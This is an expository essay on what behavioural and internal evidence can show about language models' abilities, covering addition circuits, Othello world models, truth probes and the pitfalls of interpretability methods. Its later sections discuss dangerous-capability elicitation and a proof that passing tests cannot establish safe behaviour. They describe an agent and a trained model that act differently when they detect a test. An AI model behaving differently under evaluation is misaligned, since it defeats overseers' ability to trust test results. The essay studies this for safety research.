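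The mismatch counts against using a model's account of its method as evidence of that method. It doesn't weaken the claim that the model can add, because the model got the right answer through paths that also work for other sums. People can also be wrong about how they do things they do well. The explanation still has some value, since a model that can describe carrying correctly may be able to do it in writing.

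*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) calls the Anthropic results suggestive but not definitive evidence that a language model uses a conventional algorithm. This seems fair. The two paths explain the answer to 36 + 59 well, but tracing one sum can't show how often the model uses them or where they fail.

### Errors of ten

A model's wrong answers can also provide evidence about its method, and collecting them doesn't require access to its weights. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 28% were ten too high.

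GPT-J's addition errors are often off by ten, and more of them are too low than too high. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets answers that are ten too low. But if GPT-J were forgetting to carry, these errors would be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, and they weren't. Kantamneni and Tegmark could therefore reject that explanation from the questions and answers alone. They then looked inside the model and found that the scores it gives to possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, with a slight preference for smaller ones. This explains both the errors of ten and why more of them are too low.

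Nikankin and colleagues report that GPT-J did far worse on larger numbers, getting only 23% of additions right with numbers up to 300. The two studies used different prompts, so the size of the numbers may not explain all of the difference. But Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, which is a reason to expect more errors above 99. Testing a wider range of numbers was enough to show that "GPT-J can add" is roughly true of two-digit numbers but false of three-digit ones.

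### Months added as numbers

Looking inside a model can also show that it added correctly but gave a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle answer by moving six places around it.

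To establish this, the researchers copied activations from month questions into ordinary sums. When the activations came from the question about six months after August, the model tended to answer 14, not 2 or "February". They then repeated the test with questions the model had got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October. In 63% of these trials, the copied activations produced the correct sum (30 for the October question), so the model had often added correctly but failed to turn the result into a month.

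A tester could find out that the model can add 20 and 10 by asking it to. But without looking inside, the tester wouldn't know that it had done this sum while getting the month wrong. The failures are therefore good evidence that it can't reliably count months, but not that it can't add.

### Carries from further right

Most models write a long answer from left to right, while the schoolbook method works from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 correctly, a model has to account for any carry into the hundreds. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. The units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens and brings them to 10. That carries a 1 into the hundreds, so the first digit is 4.

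Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, suspected that models look only one digit ahead. They trained probes on the internal states of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B from just before the models wrote the first digit of the answer. The probes recovered the middle digit much better than the last one, which they got right less than 24% of the time. If the models ignore the last digits at that point, they should often get the first digit wrong when the tens digits add up to 9, and rarely otherwise.

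Researchers confirmed this with sets of 100 sums chosen to test it. Both models did well when the tens digits alone determined the carry and much worse when those digits added up to 9, even if nothing carried from the units. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, had the same trouble on six-digit sums when the carry into its first group of three came from two places away. Evidence from inside the models led researchers to a weakness that wasn't apparent from the average score, since Gemma got at least 97% of first digits right on ordinary sums.

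Baeumel and colleagues also argue that this average accuracy is almost exactly what a one-digit lookahead would produce. Two digits can add up to 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the total is 9. They therefore predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5) ÷ 19, or 97.4%. This treats the totals as equally likely, but ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the prediction should be 95%. Gemma scored 97% and 98% in two versions of the test, so it probably gets some information from the last digits instead of guessing in all those cases.

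Another hypothesis could explain this. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit addition, where errors tend to put a digit off by one. In that account, a model estimates how much the columns to the right will contribute and rounds the estimate down to get the carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the tens contribute 0.9 and the units 0.12, which total 1.02, so the carry is 1. A small error could push the estimate below 1, and the model would miss the carry. For 147 + 293 the total is 1.4, so the same error would not change the carry.

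The two hypotheses predict different errors. The tens digits add up to 9 in both 140 + 250 and 144 + 255, so a model that looks only one digit ahead should get the first digit wrong equally often in both. A model that uses a noisy estimate should get it wrong more often in the second sum, where the estimate is 0.99 rather than 0.90. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Before using any probes, Baeumel and colleagues gave the models between two and eleven numbers to add, and accuracy fell steeply as the lists got longer. The probes helped explain the fall, but the scores had already shown that the models couldn't be trusted with long lists.

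### Multiplication with and without a carry

Multiplication provides further evidence that models with similar scores can use different methods. Bolton and colleagues gave small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got 61%. When the larger model got the tens digit wrong, it still got right whether the digit was odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the smaller model and about 44% expected by chance. Models from two other families showed no such pattern. Qwen3.5-2B may therefore track whether the digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, but nobody has yet looked inside the model to check.

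In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found something close to schoolbook carrying in a small network trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The network learned to carry this way only if the training examples had spaces between the digits. With spaces, the best version got 89% of products right, while a network trained without them got 1%. The spaces may have helped by giving the network a free position before each digit to work out the carry.

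In the network that learned, the activations at that position formed a ring, with the position on the ring corresponding to the size of the carry. When the researchers copied in the activations from a product with a different carry, the digit in one of the middle columns changed as expected in up to 84% of cases. The remaining errors were almost always off by one. The activations might have held the column's total rather than the carry alone, but either would be a step in long multiplication.

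### When the model writes out the steps

Dalton tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct follows the schoolbook method of addition when it writes steps such as "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before answering. The model's developers published versions from successive stages of training, and a probe could recover the carries from the activations at every stage Dalton probed. But when Dalton tried to change a carry inside the model, the rest of the sum usually didn't change as it would under the schoolbook method. One way of intervening produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 trials on the final version, and another never did.

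The written steps had clearer effects. On sums where the final version finished its answer both with and without written reasoning, it got 6.2 percentage points more right with the reasoning. Earlier versions also did better when given the final version's steps instead of their own. Hiding its earlier text about carries from the model disturbed its later predictions more than hiding randomly chosen text did.

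The written carries matter, but Dalton doesn't conclude that the model executes a conventional algorithm, and knows of no earlier work showing that a reasoning model does. The failed interventions don't rule it out, since they may have targeted the wrong place or been based on a wrong assumption about the carry's form.

Examining the written steps separately from what happens between them may help. If each written carry determines the next digit, the model follows the schoolbook method in its written work, even if it uses something like a clock to find that 6 plus 9 is 15. Similarly, a pupil who carries correctly may remember 6 + 9 in a way that no teacher taught. To test whether the model uses its written carries, researchers could change one and check whether exactly the right digits change in the rest of the answer.

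### Whether many rules amount to adding

Suppose Nikankin and colleagues are right that Llama3-8B adds with thousands of small rules. We could judge whether it can add by how wide a range of sums it gets right, by what its errors look like, or by how closely its method resembles the one taught in school. These tests give quite different verdicts on the networks that researchers have examined:

| Network | Range of success | Typical errors | Likeness to the school method |
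|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues' clock network | Nearly every possible pair | Almost none | Very slight |
| GPT-J on numbers below 100 | 80.5% | Ten too low or too high | Slight |
| Gemma-7B on two three-digit numbers | At least 97% of first digits | Wrong first digit when the tens add up to 9 | Partial, since it anticipates some carries |
| Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication network | Up to 89% | One digit out by one | Close, since it appears to hold the carries |

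A method's likeness to the one taught in school is a poor guide to its accuracy. The clock network's method looks least like the school method, yet it gets almost every possible question right, while the network that seems to carry gets at least one product in ten wrong. Anyone who required likeness would have to say that the clock network can't add. That would be the bias against unfamiliar methods that Millière and Rathkopf warn about, unless the claim is only that a network adds *as people do*.

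Memorisation alone doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics as real addition, since the school method also depends on memory. A pupil memorises the 100 sums of two single digits and applies them in every column, with a rule for carrying. The method is general because the same small table works for any number of columns. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 can't be reused in this way, so a model that relied on such rules would need new ones for answers in the thousands and more for the millions.

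A model that gets nearly all sums of numbers from 0 to 300 right can therefore add those numbers, even if it uses many rules that each cover only some of them, but such rules don't amount to an ability to add numbers of any length. People who want internal evidence can fairly say that the rules give a reason to doubt the wider claim, which the 97% score alone does not. People who rely on behaviour can answer that testing the model on longer numbers would check that claim directly.

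The pattern of errors helps with cases that fall between these two claims. If the 3% of sums that Llama3-8B gets wrong are scattered, a user can treat them as occasional slips. If they are concentrated in one kind of sum, as with Gemma, it is more accurate to say that the model can add except when a carry comes from more than one place away. Neither description requires knowing the circuit, but researchers who know it are more likely to know which sums to test.

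### What would settle it

Testing every sum in a limited range establishes how well a model adds those numbers, whatever method it uses. For example, a computer can run all 90,601 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300 through a small model.

Researchers can't test a model on every pair of ten-digit numbers, because there are about 10^20 pairs, so knowing its algorithm would be most useful here. They would have to write the proposed algorithm as an ordinary program and check that it reproduces the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They would also have to intervene on the model to show that the same steps operate in every column. They could then use the program to predict which sums the model will get wrong, including sums nobody has tried.

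Nanda and colleagues came close to this standard when they replaced most of their network's neurons with formulas and lost no accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for the most important neurons in GPT-J kept only about 75% of the performance those neurons gave. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules favoured the right answer slightly less, on average, in sums that Llama3-8B got wrong. However, they didn't use the rules to predict which wrong answer it would give.

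These studies also leave out the strongest current models. Most of those models have private weights, and they often pass large sums to software tools. Outsiders can still switch off the tools and test the models on longer and longer sums and on sums with long runs of carries.

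## How far internal evidence can be trusted

When researchers look inside a network that adds numbers, they know the right answers and can compare its steps with methods people understand. Claims that a model keeps track of a situation or holds a belief are harder to check. If such claims need internal evidence, they depend on probes and interventions, both of which can mislead even careful researchers.

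### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, one player places black discs and the other places white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which keep changing.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began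 with one of the four possible opening moves.

The network might have kept a record of the board, or it might have learned a long list of correlations between moves. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

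Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the nonlinear probes may have computed the board state themselves. Li and colleagues had a check against this, because they also probed an untrained network. That network's activations also carry some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probes applied to them got at least 25% of the squares wrong. A probe that could compute the board state without help should have done better. The check isn't conclusive, because training may have made the moves easier for a probe to use.

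The interventions provide stronger evidence. In 1,000 test positions, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves the network wrongly included or left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the network can't have memorized those answers.

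### Why "mine or yours" worked

Since linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's record of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right with these labels, but never more than 75% with black and white.

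A simplified example shows why the labels mattered so much. Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on black's turn and white on white's. A linear probe has to give this number the same weight on every turn, so any weight that helps it identify black discs on black's turns hurts it equally on white's. A nonlinear probe can identify them by combining the number with whose turn it is.

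Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. Friedman and Duede are more sceptical and think researchers may be projecting their own concepts onto the network. The interventions remove much of this worry for Othello, because edits in terms of "mine" and "yours" changed the moves as the rules require. But the worry applies fully to the earlier negative result. The researchers took a linear probe's low score as a fact about how the network stored the board, though it showed only that the network didn't store black and white in a form such a probe could read.

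### A board made of local rules

Even when the state of the board can be read from a network's internals, the network may compute it untidily. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues had found earlier. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The neuron deals only with this part of the board, whereas a person would apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere.

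Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they built a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict the neuron's activity. In one layer, the answers explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may take part in computations that short rules don't capture.

To check that the rules mattered, the researchers chose a pattern that makes a certain move legal, such as a particular diagonal line of discs, and disabled the neurons whose rules matched it. They then compared positions where this pattern made the move legal (the target positions) with positions where a different pattern did. On the 48 squares outside the centre, the move lost at least nine tenths of its probability in 34% of the target positions and 8% of the others. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns in their rules, but the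 move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most target positions, so other parts of the network must support it too.

A network that uses local rules to work out the board can still have a record of it, just as a model that uses a bag of heuristics to add small numbers can still add them. If later steps read that record, it doesn't matter here how many rules produced it. But later steps may not always read it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its record of the full board became correct. When they edited this record in late positions, the moves still changed as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average. So an intervention can show that a record is able to control the output, even in positions where the network often has another way to reach that output.

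### Directions without a coherent map

A probe can also recover the current location from a model that has no coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes nearly always chose a legal turn and found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time.

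The researchers then tested only the model's behaviour. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are valid from there. The model seldom allowed the same directions after both routes, scoring 0.10 where a true map would score 1. It also handled detours badly. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%.

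A model trained on random routes handled detours much better, but it scored only 0.50 on the same test. The map the researchers reconstructed from its directions had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Yet the probe had recovered the location from this model 99% of the time. Both models contained information about the location, but neither consistently used it to determine which directions could follow.

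Vafa and colleagues explain why choosing legal moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal map or board. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies the same tests to two Othello networks from the original study. The one trained on random games did well. The other, trained on only about 140,000 tournament games, gave different continuations for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, although nonlinear probes had read about 90% of the squares from this network. The claim that "the Othello model" represents the board is therefore well supported for the first network but doubtful for the second, which has the same design.

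### Enough of the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They trained networks a little further on new tasks whose answers depended only on the Othello board, then checked whether the networks gave matching answers for games that had reached the same board. A transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving matching answers for the same board, and was worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different boards.

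When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to report the whole board, its reports were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. They describe such a network as recovering "enough of" the board. Similarly, their transformer predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly, but after further training to predict the force on each planet, its answers fitted a different meaningless formula in each sample of solar systems, and none of the formulas resembled Newton's law of gravitation.

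These results are evidence against the claim that the networks had learned a model of the board, or of gravity, that they could readily apply to new problems. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a network uses a record of the board to choose its moves, because further training changes the weights, and a network may use a record for one task but not for the next.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how both sets of findings could be right. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes decode those squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance.

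They also retrained an Othello network and traced why it came to represent those squares. The need to predict the next move had no measurable effect, but the need to predict later moves, for which the squares might matter, was part of the reason. The network also uses the same weights at every point in the game, so what it learns about a square when the square matters carries over to positions where it doesn't.

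The network's record of the board appears to be most accurate where the next move depends on it. This suggests that the record developed partly because the information was useful, which is close to the kind of history that Dretske's account of meaning requires.

### Four conditions for belief

With Othello, researchers know what the right board is and what each change to it should do. They have no such guide when they look for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, all of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

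- **Accuracy:** The state should usually mark true sentences as true on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** It should treat rephrasings alike and respect logic, so that a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity:** Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
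- **Use:** The model should rely on it, as a believer would, when producing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal state of this kind. They look inside models for practical reasons. People reveal their beliefs by betting on them, but a model can't collect its winnings, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder later succeeded in predicting the strongest models' decisions, including imaginary bets, which weakens this argument.

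### Truth probes and the word "not"

The first probes for truth met the accuracy condition but detected something other than truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, and the probes did well on new sentences of the same kind. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give about 50%).

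Another method, by Burns and colleagues, looked for coherence, so it didn't require anyone to know which sentences were true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even though nobody knows which. This method also proved fragile when sentences contained negations. Many properties besides truth are roughly coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe, so the method could find one of those instead.

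Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain part of the problem with negation. It found two directions in the activations, one that tracks whether a sentence is true and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, their values would be:

| Sentence | General truth | Truth adjusted for negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
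| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In this version of the explanation, one direction tracks whether the sentence is true, and the other tracks whether the city it names really is the capital. The two always agree on sentences without a negation, so a probe trained only on those can't learn to separate them. If it relies on both equally, they cancel out on every negated sentence and the probe can only guess. The explanation may be incomplete, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes still failed when trained on some negated sentences.

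Evidence that models use these directions is more limited. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true and changed their answers by shifting the activations from the side associated with truth to the one associated with falsehood. But a belief would affect more than answers to "true or false?" Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model what to take out in the rain while shifting its record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the record works like a belief, the model might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

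They add that such predictions are hard to make in general, because what a system does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. For example, an honest adviser and a liar may believe the same things but say opposite things.

### Believing and accepting

Even a state that meets all four conditions might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede argue that mere acceptance, such as a barrister's working assumption that her client is innocent, could also meet them, because it guides actions across many subjects and has to be fairly consistent.

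This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from one set of true and false sentences, but it doesn't rule out using probes. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary statements and then run it while varying the evidence and the stakes in the prompt. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would be some evidence that the model has beliefs. However, some philosophers think that people's own beliefs are fragmented, with different beliefs guiding them in different situations. If they are right, a reading that changes with the situation wouldn't show that the model lacks beliefs.

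### How the methods can mislead

The untrained Othello network contains information that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use. Linear probes classified about 73% of the board squares correctly, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Yet the network's top choice of move was illegal 93% of the time. The probes could still beat the baseline because random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying all the information in it.

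Researchers intervene on a model's internals to test which parts it uses, but an intervention can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose one number inside a model is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later step reads it. A second number always stays at 0, although later steps would respond if it changed. A researcher who tests a direction halfway between the two will find that it distinguishes plural from singular subjects. If she copies the plural value along this direction into a singular sentence, the first number changes from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. Later steps respond to the second number, and the model produces a plural verb. She wrongly concludes that the model normally uses this direction to choose verbs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 and found cases of it in real language models.

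Several explanations can also fit the same network. A network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it might check whether either switch is on without the other. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

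The most general problem is how to match a network to an algorithm. To test an algorithm by swapping activations, researchers first have to decide which activations correspond to which of its steps. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if this mapping can be as complicated as the researchers like, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. On this kind of test, they also got perfect scores for language models with random weights, using the task of working out who received the milk from John. The models couldn't do the task, so the mapping itself must have produced the scores, as van Duijn and colleagues feared a nonlinear probe might.

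### Controls and new predictions

Researchers have answers to all of these problems, although each has a drawback. They can run the same analysis on an untrained network to see how much of a result comes from the method. They can look for dormant pathways by checking whether the part they changed ever varies in ordinary use. Singh and colleagues compared target positions with other positions and showed that disabling certain neurons did more than damage the network generally.

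Researchers can also require simple mappings. A linear probe has little capacity to compute the state of an Othello board by itself, so its success is stronger evidence that the network itself represents the board. But a strict method increases the risk of missing a mechanism that is there, even as it reduces the risk of finding one that isn't. Anyone who had accepted only linear probes in 2022 would have concluded from the labels then in use that the Othello network had no accurate record of the board.

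Correctly predicting new cases protects better against a mistaken account than fitting old ones does. The Othello edits worked on boards that couldn't occur in a game, and Baeumel and colleagues used probes to help choose sums that models would get wrong. A mistaken account is unlikely to get many such predictions right unless it is close to the truth in the respects that matter.

Different methods can also support the same conclusion. Nanda and colleagues studied how the Othello network records that a square is empty. They found from the weights that playing a move writes something close to the opposite of "empty" into the activations. Replacing one move with another in real games supported the same explanation. A probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones also rose from 77% to 99% at the step where the network writes this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting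 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network, but the seven models may still use them differently.

Any of these checks may leave more than one explanation, but that matters only if the explanations differ on whether the claim is true. In the two-switch example, both explanations imply that the network can detect when exactly one switch is on.

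### Large models and private weights

The Othello network has about 25 million weights and performs one task. After four years of work, researchers still have no short description for more than half the neurons in one of its layers. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2,800 times as many weights and was trained on text about a wide range of subjects.

Some methods don't carry over to models of that size. Rofin and colleagues had to repeat a network's training to find out why its features developed, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. For Gemma 2 2B, they used an approximation that applies only to the finished model and can't show how its features developed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. But they also list known faults of the method,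 including features that change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random start. They warn of a growing gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

Outsiders cannot examine the internals of a model whose weights are private. They can study a model with public weights instead, but the results may not carry over, because models with the same design can learn different things from different data, as the two Othello networks did. If every claim that a model has or lacks a capacity needed internal evidence, only the developer could supply that evidence for a private model, and nobody else could check it.

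### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a mechanism in a model is stronger evidence against the capacity when the search was likely to find the mechanism if it existed. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely as not to have the mechanism, and the search never reports a mechanism that isn't there. If the search would find a real one only 30% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate that the mechanism exists from 50% to 41%. If it would find one 95% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to 5%.

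For large language models, the lower figure is probably more realistic. Researchers may use the wrong labels, as they did with black and white, look in the wrong layer or require too simple a form. The model may also have the capacity through a different mechanism than the one they expected. Dalton's failure to change a carry inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't carry.

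A failed search for a mechanism would be stronger evidence of its absence if the same method had already found mechanisms known to be present in comparable networks. Singh and colleagues offer their catalogue of Othello neurons partly so that others can check whether their own methods recover the same rules. The evidence would also be stronger if the researchers who ran the search had tried several ways of labelling what they were looking for, and if a second team using different methods had also found nothing.

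Finding what the model does instead would be stronger evidence still. If another mechanism accounts for nearly all of the model's successes and also predicts its mistakes, there is little left for the missing mechanism to explain. Behaviour can also help. A probe read the taxi models' locations correctly more than 90% of the time, but the best evidence that the models lacked a coherent map came later, from the directions they gave.

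## How the evidence needed depends on the claim and its use

Some claims are harder to settle from behaviour than the claim that the taxi models had a coherent map. How much behaviour can show depends on what the claim says, and people need to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm.

### Claims about dangerous tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended computer network. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of one, and the testers confirm that nobody helped it, it can. The network's owner has no reason to care whether the model understands networks or pieced the attack together from text it had read. One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

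Showing that a model can't do something takes much more evidence than showing that it can. Suppose a model fails 100 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would fail all 100 attempts more often than not, and an attacker who let it try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

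Those figures also apply only to the way the testers used the model. Trying to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Testers can write clearer prompts, give the model software tools and more time to reason, or train it further on the task. For example, GPT-4 solved many more scrambled-alphabet puzzles when it could run code. A model's score is therefore a lower bound on what it could do with better elicitation, if its successes are genuine and it hasn't memorised the answers.

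Further training may teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The difference matters to a psychologist who wants to know what the model had learned before that training. It matters less to someone assessing the danger of a model with public weights, because anyone can download and train it. The developer of a private model can prevent others from doing this, so an ability that appears only after further training may add little to that model's risk.

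The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Suggested methods include prompt engineering, tools and further training. Most of the evaluations the code lists are behavioural, such as task-based tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

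### Claims that a model will behave well

A developer may also want to say that its model will behave well wherever people use it. This covers situations that nobody has tested, and the model may be able to tell some tests from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that passing tests can't establish such a claim under three assumptions:

1. The testers see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
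2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Suppose two models give each response with the same probability in every tested situation. They then produce any given set of test results with the same probability, so no way of scoring the results can tell the models apart better than chance.

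The third assumption matters most. It would be a problem for addition too, except that testers can draw sums at random from the range they care about, and there is no reason to expect a program that adds to treat those sums differently because they are in a test. But a language model that recognises tests may behave differently in them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava and a bridge. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails around it. The first agent avoids the lava with or without rails, while the second takes a risky shortcut when it sees few rails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the rails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

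A tester who thought of removing the rails would have caught the second agent without looking inside it. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to choose one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in use. The model was perfect on the wording it was trained on, but got only 15.9% of cases right when the prompts used other words. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training methods, but gives no estimate of how often developers do so by accident.

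The paper also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of responses, and *I* measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. If the input reveals nothing, *I* is zero and the probabilities must be the same. If *I* is 0.01, they could differ by up to 14 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than one point, testers would have to reduce *I* to 0.00005. They can lower *I* by testing on samples of real use, but even a perfect match between tests and use wouldn't guarantee that they saw a very rare failure.

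### Whether internal evidence escapes the argument

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording activations as well as answers. Two models that give the same answers in a test may compute them differently, and the activations could show the difference. In the lava example, researchers might find that both agents represent the number of guardrails. They could then alter that representation during a test and see which agent leaves the safe path.

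The same proof applies, however, if two models have identical activations as well as identical answers in every tested situation. Weights are a different kind of evidence, because the weights, together with the input and any random choices, determine everything the model will do. Someone who fully understood them could predict the model's behaviour in untested situations. No one can do this for a large model, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current methods could guarantee good behaviour.

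Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers needed to understand models' internals before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted interpretability, the study of those internals, to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability alone would not reliably find deceptive AI. He thought behavioural methods wouldn't be fully reliable either, and wanted developers to use both as separate layers of defence.

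These positions are compatible, since a method can be urgently needed and still not be enough. In December 2025 Nanda's team said it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods that help with specific safety problems. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei presented interpretability as one defence among several.

Developers already combine behavioural and internal evidence to some extent. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included studies of internal representations alongside behavioural tests. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether current internal methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. They also warn that a partial or mistaken account of a model's internals can create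 false confidence. A developer who finds no sign of bad intentions inside a model should therefore still restrict what it can do and monitor its behaviour.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre that developed it, the training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. The developers presented Centaur in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. A critical commentary, also titled *Centaur*, acknowledges that the model predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments.

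That is excellent evidence that Centaur predicts human choices, but whether it makes choices *as people do* is a question about its algorithm. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same kind of system would probably predict any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) tests how much the close fit proves, using one of Centaur's main tasks. In the task, a player chooses between two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The player then chooses between two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure slowly change.

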